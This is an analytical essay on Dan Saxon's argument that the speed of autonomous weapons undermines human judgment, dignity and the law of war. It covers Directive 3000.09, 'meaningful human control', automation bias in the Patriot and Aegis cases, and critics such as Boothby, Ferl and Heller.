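# Dan Saxon on the speed of autonomous weapons and human judgment in war

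## What does Saxon say about speed in war?

Dan Saxon is an international lawyer who writes about autonomous weapons and the law of war. He was a senior prosecutor at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and later taught at Leiden University College in The Hague. He argues that autonomous weapons threaten human judgment mainly because they are fast. Once machines find and attack targets in a fraction of a second, people have no time to reason about the use of force, and software makes decisions that Saxon thinks people should make.

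In his doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), Saxon follows the US Department of Defense in defining an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Arguably such weapons have existed for decades. Phalanx, a gun system that many navies mount on their ships, can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Harpy, an Israeli missile, circles over a wide area for hours, picks up the signals of enemy radars and destroys them, so the last human decision is to launch it. However, Harpy's manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person is always involved when the system acquires a target, while the company's promotional material described a weapon that finds and destroys radars autonomously.

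Writers usually sort these weapons by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person is in the loop if she must approve each attack, on the loop if the weapon acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if she cannot intervene in time. Saxon counts soldiers and commanders as out of the loop whenever a weapon reacts too quickly for them to influence it, whatever their role in the manual.

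### From one directive to a general argument

Saxon came to the topic as a visiting professor at Cambridge in 2010–11, when he began work on an edited volume about new military technology and the law. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the Directive, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

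Saxon criticized that phrase first, in a 2014 article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *A human touch*, and again in a 2016 book chapter with the same main title. In the chapter he predicts that the growing speed of the technology, together with the pressure to put military necessity and advantage first, will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". Here he uses speed to object to one government's policy, because a rule that calls for human judgment is of little use if the weapon leaves no time for it.

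The dissertation, which he defended in December 2016, is much broader. Saxon extends the objection to every formula of this kind, including "meaningful human control", the phrase many states and campaigners use for the human role they want to preserve. He also describes what people lose when they stop using their own judgment, and examines the problem under human rights law, criminal law and the law of state responsibility.

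Saxon's latest full statement of the argument is his book *Fighting Machines* (2021), which differs from his dissertation mostly in emphasis. In the dissertation he objects to delegating "complex, value-based judgments". The corresponding phrase in the book, as quoted in Ferl's (2022) review, is "moral judgement". The publisher's summary of the book lists three propositions instead of the dissertation's four, omitting the separate one about the function of law. Both lists begin with the claim about speed.

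The policy Saxon started from is still changing. The Department of Defense's 2023 reissue of the Directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, keeps the wording about human judgment. It does not require a human in the loop, and War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, describes this omission as intentional. According to TalksOnLaw's *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*, the Directive is now under revision after a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

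### Why speed and not autonomy

Early in the dissertation Saxon writes that the greatest challenge to human dignity and to international law is "the speed of autonomous weapon systems, and not their autonomy per se". His reasoning is short. Autonomous weapons communicate with each other and attack within microseconds. People cannot act at that pace, so armed forces that use such weapons must hand over more and more of the power and responsibility for fighting. (Later in the same chapter the unit is milliseconds, which are a thousand times longer, and he ties neither figure to a particular weapon. Nobody can weigh a decision in either interval, so the argument survives, but it is probably best to read both numbers as "too fast for a person".)

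He then sets out four propositions. In plain words:

1. The faster autonomous weapons operate, the fewer chances people have to reason, and the less their reasoning is worth.
2. When the weapons devalue human reasoning in this way, killing people with them violates human dignity and therefore international law.
3. The use of these weapons undermines what law is for and how people apply it.
4. Designers must make people and machines depend on each other, which Saxon calls co-active design. This should slow the weapons to a pace at which people can obey the law and do the thinking that suits people better than machines.

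The first of these is a prediction about technology, and the second depends heavily on it. Saxon holds that killing by machine becomes a violation when the weapons have displaced human reasoning, not that it is wrong in itself. If someone showed that fast weapons leave room for reasoning, much of his case would fail. He is also more permissive than the four propositions suggest. In the formal list he submitted with the dissertation, Saxon attributes the damage to law only to the "unregulated" use of autonomous weapons. He accepts there that some uses can be lawful, as long as people make the assessments that involve competing values.

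Right after blaming speed, Saxon gives his central thesis, which is about delegation. He argues that handing complex, value-based judgments to machines erodes human dignity and, with it, international law. That thesis also applies to slow machines that make such judgments, so speed cannot be his only objection. The two claims fit together if delegation is the wrong and speed causes it. A government may sincerely intend to keep people in charge, but the pace of the weapons will prevent it from doing so.

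This is also why Saxon asks whether there are responsibilities of human reasoning that people should never delegate to machines. Much of the debate asks instead whether a person or a machine should decide to kill. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban, and the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied that a ban would deprive armed forces of a useful means of complying with the law. Saxon thinks that in this exchange, optimists and pessimists about technology keep repeating the same arguments.

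Saxon asks which decisions machines can take over, rather than which weapons to allow. He thinks machines can do much of what soldiers already do by reflex, such as close-quarters combat far from civilians, and can gather and combine intelligence. People should keep what he calls value-based decisions, which weigh competing values such as military necessity and humanity. His examples include fighting in cities and keeping security in a prisoner-of-war camp. This division seems more useful than accepting or rejecting autonomous weapons as a class. It is harder to apply than it looks, however, because a fight can start to require value-based decisions when a civilian walks into it, and at high speed a person may not notice the change.

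### Why armed forces want faster weapons

In Saxon's account, armed forces want to win, and nobody sets out to get rid of human judgment. He grants that developing faster and more autonomous weapons is quite logical from a military point of view. He cites NATO doctrine that coalition forces should keep up a higher rate of activity than their opponent. He also quotes a US Army colonel who wrote in 2006 that decisions about new automated systems are "about speed of service", and a computer scientist who told a meeting in Geneva in 2016 that "'man-in-the-loop' means you lose". The doctrine and remarks prove nothing about how any actual battle would go, but the logic does not need much proof. If two sides have similar weapons, the side that waits for a person to approve each shot will shoot second.

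Defenders have even less choice about speed, because the attacker sets it. Saxon cites a 2015 estimate by the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that at least thirty countries had defensive systems like the Phalanx. These systems are supervised by people but built for attacks that may come too quickly for a person to respond to.

Swarms make the problem worse because they consist of many autonomous machines that communicate and act together faster than one person can direct them. Their algorithms imitate flocks of birds and schools of fish. The US Navy had already tested thirteen autonomous boats that could together protect a friendly vessel and attack enemy ships. It had also developed LOCUST, a system of cheap flying weapons that share information and overwhelm an enemy by numbers. Saxon calls swarm technology a "tipping point" because larger and faster swarms will make it impossible,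 or nearly so, to keep human reasoning in the system.

Saxon argues that autonomous machines differ from earlier forces in their independence and in how fast they exchange information and carry out decisions. This is his answer to the objection that commanders have always directed forces too large and scattered to watch, as in the Second World War, when they supervised units across several continents and oceans. The answer is fair, because although a general in 1944 could not see most of what his units did, the people in those units could stop and think about an order.

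Saxon also says that states fear falling behind. Autonomous weapons make the states that have them feel more confident and the others feel threatened, and the losers of a war tend to copy the winners. Saxon quotes a US Army officer, Lieutenant Colonel Matt Dooley, who said in 2015 that the battlefield of 2025 would include robots "whether we invest in it or not".

That year has passed, and the pressure continues. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* (2025) describes an expectation that swarms will be key to superiority in future wars because they would bring more mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. In *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, Fleming (2025) reports a warning from Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law who co-edited the volume that contains Saxon's 2016 chapter, that countries rushing to adopt autonomous systems risk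 overlooking crucial safeguards. Bhuta is talking about the speed of adoption, not the speed of a weapon in combat. Saxon's account connects the two, because states hurry to acquire these weapons partly out of fear of meeting a faster enemy.

### Necessity against humanity

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armed forces fight. Saxon describes it as an attempt to balance military necessity and humanity. The principle of military necessity permits the lawful force an army needs to defeat its enemy. The principle of humanity forbids suffering and destruction that are not needed for a legitimate military purpose.

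Two rules put this balance into practice, and speed affects both. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Applying it takes thought because somebody has to compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. The rule of feasible precautions requires an attacker to take the steps that are practicable in the circumstances to verify targets and spare civilians. What is practicable depends partly on how much time there is, so a faster war could lower the legal standard even if its wording stayed the same.

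Greater speed gives armies real advantages, and Saxon does not expect legal appeals alone to make them slow down. He concedes that arguments from human dignity will struggle against "the simple need of soldiers and armies to survive", and he admits to "a certain arrogance" in suggesting that soldiers go without weapons that might reduce their exposure to danger. Still, he argues that it would be folly to destroy dignity and freedom for strategic advantage. This gives states a reason to hold back, but no assurance that their enemies will do the same.

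Saxon expects that putting speed ahead of measured reasoning will tilt the law's balance, and in context he plainly means towards military necessity. Much of this shift would happen before any shot is fired, because the people who buy weapons ask above all whether a new system will help them reach a military objective. Saxon points out that today's research decisions shape what armed forces can do for decades, so he wants states to check at the design stage that a weapon leaves room for human reasoning and can comply with the law.

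## Can people supervise weapons that act faster than they can think?

In 2015 US Navy officials said that a person would always monitor LOCUST, a swarm of cheap flying weapons, and would be "able to step in and take control as desired". Saxon quotes them in his dissertation and doubts that such a person could do much.

Saxon argues that autonomous weapons are acting faster and faster, and that past some speed an operator can no longer supervise them in practice, even if she is formally still in the loop or on the loop. The software decides before she can read her screen, so she cannot see a bad decision coming, and the attack is over before she could stop it.

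The argument applies most strongly to a person on the loop, who can only veto the system's actions. Saxon reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues published in 1983. At level six, the supervisor can veto an action before the computer carries it out, but the less time she has to decide, the less useful the veto is. Saxon also describes planning software that adjusts individual vehicles' tasks by itself, while the operator periodically updates the general plan. The adjustments come faster than the updates, so even when everything works, the vehicles no longer fully follow the plan the operator last approved.

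Saxon argues that making a weapon wait for a person's approval may fail as a safeguard because the person may not know enough to judge the attack. His example is SoSITE, a US research programme in which one pilot commands a swarm of uncrewed aircraft. Before deciding to attack, the pilot receives "only a limited amount of information", and software does most of the engagement planning and weapon selection. The US military would call this semi-autonomous, but Saxon finds it hard to distinguish from a fully autonomous system. He is probably right, but the problem is limited information as much as speed, since a slower swarm that sent the pilot the same summary would not give her any more to base her decision on.

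A weapon that processes information quickly doesn't also have to fire quickly. In his chapter on the law of war, Saxon grants that an autonomous weapon, which has no fear for its own survival, can hold its fire for longer than a soldier could and so reduce doubt about a target. Fast software can therefore give people more time as well as less. His argument about speed and human judgment is strongest where the enemy's actions determine how quickly the weapon must respond.

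Saxon thinks good records do not solve the problem. Investigators can later find the basis for a machine's decision in the data, but by then nobody can act on what they find, and he thinks the meaning of the decision is lost as well. He takes this idea from John Stuart Mill, who warned that words people merely repeat stop suggesting the ideas behind them. The claim that meaning is lost seems too strong, since Saxon himself notes elsewhere that people can check software after the event and reprogram it, which is more than they can do with a soldier's mind. Records may well prevent the next mistake, but Saxon's argument requires only that they come too late for anyone to exercise judgment over the last one.

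The law has a related difficulty. An attacker must take all feasible precautions, and Saxon asks what "feasible" will mean when weapons react in microseconds. He sets out the five questions that US military personnel must answer when they estimate harm to civilians:

- Have they positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage?
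- If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
- Is that excessive for the advantage gained, and should a higher commander decide?

People need minutes or hours for this deliberate assessment. Saxon fears a time when every threat is immediate and such assessment becomes "impossible and/or suicidal". An army could then skip most of the questions and truthfully say that nothing more was feasible. But he also cites the argument that better technology makes more things practicable, so the law requires more. If a machine can answer the first three questions in an instant, an army has less excuse for not asking them. The last question is harder to hand over to a machine because it calls for a value-based decision.

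### Why Saxon rejects the two standards

If Saxon is right about supervision, rules that demand "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" face serious problems. He has three objections to them.

One problem with standards such as "meaningful human control" is that they are vague. It is unclear whether programming a weapon counts as control, or whether a person has to watch the attack and be able to intervene. It is also unclear whether "meaningful" describes the operator's reasoning or the result of the attack. Saxon quotes Israel's statement to a UN meeting in 2015 that even the states that used the phrase understood it differently.

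More precise versions do not satisfy Saxon either. The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to call it off. Saxon objects that no rule of war requires full awareness, that the second condition would outlaw artillery shells and rockets that nobody can redirect in flight, and that the third would outlaw Phalanx. Horowitz and Scharre asked only for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Saxon finds this too loose and wonders what a "conscious" decision is when people must react to their instruments almost instantly.

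The Phalanx objection is awkward for Saxon because if a weapon that fires without human thought can be used lawfully for decades, speed cannot be the whole problem. He replies in a footnote that defensive systems such as Phalanx are less likely to involve complex values than weapons designed to attack people. That answer is sensible, but it narrows his argument, because lost supervision then matters only where there was a value-based decision to supervise.

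The weakest of the three objections is that the phrases are not legal standards and distract from what existing law requires. Many people who use "meaningful human control" want states to write new law, and a proposed rule isn't law until states adopt it.

Finally, Saxon applies his objection about speed to both standards, having first raised it against the Directive. The objection does not depend on how the standards are worded, so a better definition would help only if it also guaranteed the operator some time to think.

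Saxon admits that his own central concept, human dignity, could also be called vague. He replies that dignity has been a foundation of international law for generations. That gives it a longer legal history than the newer phrases, but doesn't make its meaning clearer.

### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09 was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The Directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. Saxon thought this distinction was already becoming less clear. His 2016 chapter gives the example of a new long-range anti-ship missile that the United States called semi-autonomous, although it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify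 and destroy a target without human oversight.

The 2023 version kept the original's limited scope and its wording on human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The organisation also urged the department to make its weapon reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

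The revision now under way comes amid pressure to adopt AI quickly. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI quotes the Secretary of War's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and lobbies Congress for a statutory minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, but Saxon's objection would still apply if the statute required a person to be involved but did not require that she have time to think.

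International rules are further off. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have not agreed on what kind of control this requires. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will keep drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず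 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

### Can people do their judging before launch?

Many lawyers would say that Saxon looks for human judgment too late in the process. Schmitt and Thurnher, the military lawyers who oppose a ban, argue that people are never really out of the loop, because they decide when and where to use a weapon and what limits to build into it. In a passage Saxon quotes, they suggest that future combat may move too fast for human operators to keep up, but they think the important decisions come earlier.

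The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) lists three kinds of control that have emerged from the Geneva talks: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which people use it, and control through interaction between people and the machine during use. People can exercise much of the first two before launch, so if Saxon is right about speed, his argument rules out only the third.

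William Boothby, a British specialist in the law of targeting, makes the most careful case for exercising human judgment before an attack. He told the 2015 UN meeting that planners may sometimes be able to determine that a weapon's attacks will comply with the law "in all foreseeable circumstances". For an autonomous aircraft, the planner would choose the area to search or the object to attack, the munitions, the technology for recognising targets and how reliably it must recognise them.

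Saxon answers that this brings the weapon only "to the entrance of the battlespace". War is too fluid for anyone to foresee every change in circumstances and program a machine for it. The software decides whatever the planner leaves out, whether on purpose or by default.

Armies already use weapons they cannot call back, and one could object to Saxon's answer on those grounds. He tells the story of Bill Clinton, who ordered cruise missiles launched at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in Baghdad and was aghast to learn that they carried no cameras and could not turn around. Much could have changed on the ground while they flew, but that did not make them illegal. Those missiles, however, were flying to a building that people had chosen. An autonomous weapon still has to pick its target after launch, and an unforeseen change does the most harm to that choice. I would say Saxon's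 answer holds for weapons that search for a target but would not hold for weapons that only travel to one.

Saxon makes an exception for relatively depopulated or exclusively military areas, where he accepts Boothby's view that careful planning may be enough for a whole mission. Given the limits of machine vision in 2016, he thought a weapon programmed to seek out and attack only the enemy could be lawful only in places such as deserts or the high seas, where civilians are very unlikely to be present and nobody needs to assess proportionality. Even there, the weapon would have to recognise an enemy trying to surrender.

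With that exception, Saxon and Boothby disagree less than they seem to. Boothby says planning is sometimes sufficient, and Saxon says it is not sufficient in most of the places where people fight. How long the weapon searches probably matters as much as where. Switchblade, a small missile that US soldiers carried in Afghanistan, can circle for up to ten minutes before it attacks, and a planner can predict a fair amount of what will happen on one hillside in that time. Harpy can circle for many hours, so Saxon's point about contingencies applies much more strongly to it, although Switchblade may well strike sooner after launch. The delay between the planner's decision and the attack, rather than the speed of the machine, undermines her judgment.

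Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer, wrote the chapter that follows Saxon's in the 2016 volume. Its title refers to "managing the inevitability" of taking the man out of the loop. Corn assumes that people will be removed and that armed forces will have to manage this, whereas Saxon wants to use design to keep people involved. They roughly agree on where the technology is going. Saxon also cites Corn in support of checking at the design stage that a weapon can comply with the law, and thanks him for the thought that there is some arrogance in denying soldiers safer weapons.

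### People who have time and still defer

An operator who has enough time to think can still accept whatever the machine outputs. This is called automation bias, and slowing a weapon down would not necessarily cure it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that military AI needs users who can exercise appropriate judgment, not only systems that are free from bias.

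Saxon says little about this question, though three passages in his dissertation chapter on weapons technology come near it. The closest is about the F-35 fighter. Pilots of older jets had to interpret data from several sensors to tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one, whereas the F-35's computer combines the data and presents the result. A Dutch air force colonel told Saxon, "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know", and added that at least he would not have to worry about it. Saxon takes this as evidence that the F-35 is more autonomous than its label suggests, but it is an equally good example of a person who has stopped checking the computer's results.

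In the other two passages the mistakes have different causes. Drone crews who watch a house for hours grow bored and complacent because the work is too slow, and may then kill civilians by mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread their Aegis combat system, which correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing. They thought it was descending and shot it down. More deference to the system might have saved the passengers.

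The best-known military case of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training, and the missile they fired killed both airmen. About ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The people in Washington who wrote Directive 3000.09 had these failures in mind. Saxon reports, from a military lawyer's account, that the drafting process included studies of how Patriot and Aegis had performed.

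The Patriot operators were not out of the loop in Saxon's sense. A minute is short for people who believe a missile is coming at them, but it is long enough to question a label on a screen. The case therefore shows that a human veto can fail at machine speeds well below those that would make it impossible. It does not show how much the time limit contributed to the failure, because the operators also had too little training.

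CSET compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and found that organisations can use the same technologies differently, depending on their doctrine, training and procedures. These choices can create automation bias or reduce it. Even when efforts to reduce it succeed, accidents remain possible, especially under stress. The findings are encouraging for keeping people in charge of weapons when operators have a minute to act, but training can do little when they have only a millisecond.

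People's tendency to defer to AI seems to vary with their experience of it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These were members of the public answering a survey, so the results are weak evidence about trained crews. Soldiers may do better. A study comparing cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public found that the cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated, though the researchers describe their findings as limited.

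Neither experiment can test Saxon's main claim, because researchers have to give people time to choose in order to record their choices, and his claim is about weapons that leave no such time. Researchers could measure what happens when an operator has a few seconds, enough to press a button but not to check anything. ARI argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy useful in war, such as the need for quick decisions. If so, Saxon would have understated his case, since speed would begin to damage supervision long before it made intervention impossible.

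## What does Saxon think is lost when people stop judging?

In the dignity chapter of his dissertation, Saxon argues that by handing complex, value-based decisions to machines "we violate the human dignity of the living". He is more concerned with the living, above all the soldiers and commanders who used to make these decisions, than with the people the weapons kill. Most people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity focus on those killed.

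### Whose dignity?

Saxon reaches this view by disagreeing with two opponents of the weapons: Peter Asaro, a leader of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Christof Heyns, who was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. According to Saxon, Asaro holds that people deserve respect before anyone takes their lives, and that this includes a valid reason, which an algorithm's calculation cannot supply. Asaro adds that algorithms are "locked in" and cannot grow morally as a person can. Heyns holds that a dignified death is the counterpart of a dignified life, and that it requires some human thought about whether to kill.

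Saxon sees some merit in this, because soldiers sometimes hold back for no military reason, which a robot would not do. At Fredericksburg in December 1862, Confederate troops beat off a Union attack but chose not to strike at the weakened enemy. One of their officers later explained that they "had no want of it".

Still, the law of war has never required an army to give its victims a reason. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier without explaining why, and civilians who die in a proportionate attack will probably never learn the attacker's reasoning. In extreme cases, an army retreating through its own country may destroy things that civilians need to survive, and Saxon finds no duty to tell them why.

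This rules out a duty to inform the victim, but Asaro could make the weaker claim that somebody must have had a reason, whether or not the victim ever hears it. Saxon ought to have some sympathy with that claim, since he warns at the end of the same chapter that fast weapons will lead to "a de facto absence of 'reasons' for lethal force".

He also points out that international courts treat the right to life and protection from degrading treatment as separate. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001 that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. In a case against Turkey, the European Court of Human Rights found that a father had suffered degrading treatment when he was shown the mutilated body of his son, whom security forces had killed. It found that the son had not, because he was dead. The International Criminal Court does count some abuse of corpses, such as burying them in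 latrine pits, as an outrage upon dignity, but that concerns the treatment of the body, not the killing. Saxon concludes that what matters is how people are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us".

These cases show that a killing does not automatically count as an attack on dignity, but none of them dealt with killing by machine, so they leave open whether that could be one. The law is also not uniform. In a footnote, Saxon cites a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, under which a state that violates the right to life also violates human dignity.

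It is hard to tell how far Saxon disagrees with Asaro and Heyns. In his opening chapter, he calls their conclusion, that killing people with autonomous weapons violates human dignity, "correct" but their rationale "flawed". In the dignity chapter, however, he says using the weapons does not undermine dignity "per se", and an otherwise lawful killing by one does not violate the dignity of the person killed. The passages are consistent if he means that such killings will violate *somebody's* dignity once the weapons have displaced human reasoning. But Asaro's conclusion was about the victim, so Saxon has replaced it more than agreed with it.

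Saxon is closer to Heyns. He notes that Heyns also thought officers lose dignity when they no longer make the decision, and in his own argument he uses Heyns's remark that people who hand over such decisions "cease to be moral agents".

### How judgment might decline

Saxon's argument starts from the idea that people learn to judge by reflecting on their own important experiences and on the experiences of others. Some of what they learn is hard to put into rules. A former US Army intelligence specialist told Saxon that soldiers can enter a place and "get a feeling about it" that is often correct.

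Fast weapons take away the experience and the time to reflect. If the software finishes an engagement before anyone can think about it, the officer in charge has made no decision she can learn from. Over time, Saxon argues, people become less able to deal with difficult problems. They also have fewer chances to use the judgment they still have, even in situations a person would handle better than a machine. And they lose responsibility, because no person makes the decision and answers for it.

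Saxon's last step is to connect this loss to dignity. He ties dignity to personal autonomy, which includes the ability to reason and choose for oneself. In the later book, according to Ferl's review, he understands dignity primarily as moral agency. On either account, people who no longer reason about the use of force have given up part of their dignity. Saxon finds the same worry in much older writers, including Pico della Mirandola, who warned in 1486 against losing the power of reason "through slothful inaction".

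Given what Saxon means by dignity, an officer who gets no chance to use her judgment loses something at once, however good her judgment is. But the claim that officers will gradually become worse at judging is an empirical prediction, and the chapter cites no study of people losing a skill after a machine took it over. Saxon relies mostly on philosophers and judges, with some research on how social experience shapes thought. These sources make it plausible that judgment grows through use, but they offer little evidence on how fast it fades or whether training could maintain it.

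Training might do quite a lot to preserve judgment. Many armies go decades without a major war, and their officers still practise decisions in exercises and study old campaigns. This is consistent with Saxon's own account, since he counts reflection on other people's experience as a source of judgment. The decline would probably be worse in an army where nobody had ever made such a decision and so nobody could teach it. But Saxon hasn't shown that these human capacities "will inevitably diminish", as he claims.

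It is also debatable whether setting aside one's judgment always means losing dignity. In a footnote, Saxon cites Dan Zupan, who suggests that soldiers who suspend their private judgment of other people in complex circumstances may be showing "moral humility", because they admit they could be mistaken. An officer could claim the same humility when she defers to a machine that she has good reason to think is more accurate. Saxon does not respond to Zupan's point.

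### What happens to law if machines apply it?

Saxon makes a similar argument about law. Following a 1942 article by the jurist Charles Clark, he says that law adjusts rights between people, and between individuals and the state, according to the state's ideological purposes. People have to make these adjustments, both when they write laws and when they apply them. Sometimes they rightly apply a law in an unusual way, or not at all, to protect something more important. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Saxon adds that law also strengthens respect for moral values and makes people feel they are taking part in their community's affairs.

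People may program an autonomous weapon to follow the law, but after launch the machine evaluates how the law applies. Saxon expects fewer people will then understand how the law is applied, and fewer still will be able to apply it or use it to their benefit. He also thinks law consists of norms that guide human behaviour and provide a standard for evaluating it. If nobody is responsible for a decision, there is no human behaviour to evaluate.

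This argument is less convincing than the one about dignity. To program a weapon to respect proportionality, lawyers and engineers would have to understand the rule very well, and courts could still examine what the weapon did. Knowledge of the law would probably survive in a smaller group of specialists. Having fewer people who know the law would hurt armed forces, where commanders need to know the rules because they apply them. It is less clear why it would weaken law in the rest of society, where hardly anyone has ever applied the law of targeting.

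Saxon concedes that, in a "practical and strictly legal sense", no harm is done if high-speed algorithms make the right decisions under the law. Someone who cares only about whether attacks are lawful would therefore have no reason to object to a sufficiently reliable machine. Saxon's remaining objections are the harm to people's abilities and dignity and the danger that they could not stop a wrong decision in time.

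### Autopilots, trauma and short wars

Saxon distinguishes autonomous weapons from the machines people already trust with important tasks. Autopilots fly airliners for much of the journey, and a computer program controlled the New Horizons spacecraft when it passed Pluto in 2015, some three billion miles from Earth. These machines follow "mechanical" rules, such as altitude levels or speed limits, that normally require little human thought. An autonomous weapon may have to apply complex and sometimes contradictory principles while circumstances change, and its decisions destroy lives.

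This answer works well for the autopilot but less well for driverless cars, which Saxon also puts on the mechanical side, because a car in a crowded street has to do more than keep to the speed limit. The answer also explains why losing some skills would be worse than losing others, but it doesn't help show that people will lose them. Pilots have worked with autopilots for decades, so aviation would have been an obvious place to look for evidence, but Saxon uses the autopilot only to draw his distinction.

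The objection about trauma is harder to answer. Saxon accepts that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers exposure to violence and the burden of deciding when every option is bad. This could also protect civilians, since traumatised soldiers sometimes take revenge. He replies that dignity is more than the absence of suffering, and that delegating important decisions is "not worth the price" in the long term. He adds in a footnote that painful memories may help prevent wars, and cites Japanese veterans of the Second World War who believe that their generation's experiences kept Japan pacifist.

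Saxon asks soldiers to accept a serious and fairly certain harm so that people in general keep an ability that might otherwise decline. He may be right, but he gives no way of comparing that harm with the possible decline. Elsewhere in the chapter, he concedes that leaving decisions to vulnerable human soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths, and he follows Heyns in holding that dignity must in some cases override even the right to life. He doesn't say how many deaths would be too many. The answer also matters to civilians near the fighting, whose judgment he isn't trying to preserve.

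In his chapter on the law of war, Saxon considers the argument that fast swarms would make wars "sharp, but short". A swarm could overwhelm an enemy quickly and bring peace sooner, with fewer casualties among the attackers and possibly among civilians. If concern for dignity kept such weapons out of use, it could increase the suffering the law of war is supposed to reduce.

Saxon replies that armed forces don't have to choose, because machines can take over many functions and reduce suffering while people keep the complex decisions. But the benefit in this objection comes from speed, and a swarm that waits for people to make decisions might not win so quickly. His reply would work for slower tasks, or for attacks that people can plan fully in advance.

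Saxon has a cleverer reply to a related case, in which an autonomous weapon could act faster and more accurately than soldiers to stop an armed group from mistreating prisoners. He agrees that law and dignity might then require its use, but argues that a commander needs training, experience and knowledge to recognise such a case, and will not develop them if autonomous weapons become the default. This is probably his best argument for keeping people in practice, because it appeals to someone who wants to use the weapons well. It still depends on the unproven claim that judgment will decline.

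Saxon could also have questioned the premise that vigorous wars are short, which was already in the US Army's Lieber Code in 1863. No one knows whether swarms would shorten a war in which both sides had them.

### Is human judgment good enough to protect?

Ferl, who reviewed Saxon's book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, thinks he separates what the living lose from what the dead lose too sharply. Saxon writes that "we must choose between different dignities", either saving lives now or keeping people's humanity and moral agency over the long run. Ferl calls these two sides of the same coin. A system that selects targets from data with racial or gender biases violates the dignity of the people it targets, and operators who blindly rely on it give up their own moral agency. This criticism seems right, and Saxon could accept it with little change to his argument. He needs to show that operators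 are injured, and he can do that without denying that victims are too.

Ferl also objects that soldiers do not always show the moral judgment Saxon credits them with. Saxon cites Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote thoughtfully about killing, but Ferl thinks Saxon does not account for the soldiers who behaved inhumanely in the same war.

Saxon says a lot about human cruelty, at least in the dissertation. Asaro had complained that algorithms cannot grow morally, and Saxon answers that many people cannot either, citing examples from the Holocaust to the Islamic State. He could save his account of dignity by replying to Ferl that moral agency is the capacity to choose, which people have even when they choose badly. But the more he stresses how badly people behave, the less obvious it is that the rest of the world should accept extra risk to keep them making the decisions.

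Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Real people in combat are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller expects machines eventually to comply with the law of war better than people do. His argument bears on Saxon's view, although when he answers the moral objections to these weapons, he responds to Heyns and other writers and does not discuss Saxon.

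Some of Heller's criticism does not apply to Saxon, who had already accepted that machines may sometimes follow the rules on targeting better than people. Saxon also agrees with Heller that the law of war does not require compassion. But Heller thinks that if an autonomous weapon could reduce civilian casualties, the law would require a state to use it instead of soldiers. Saxon would still want people to make the value-based decisions.

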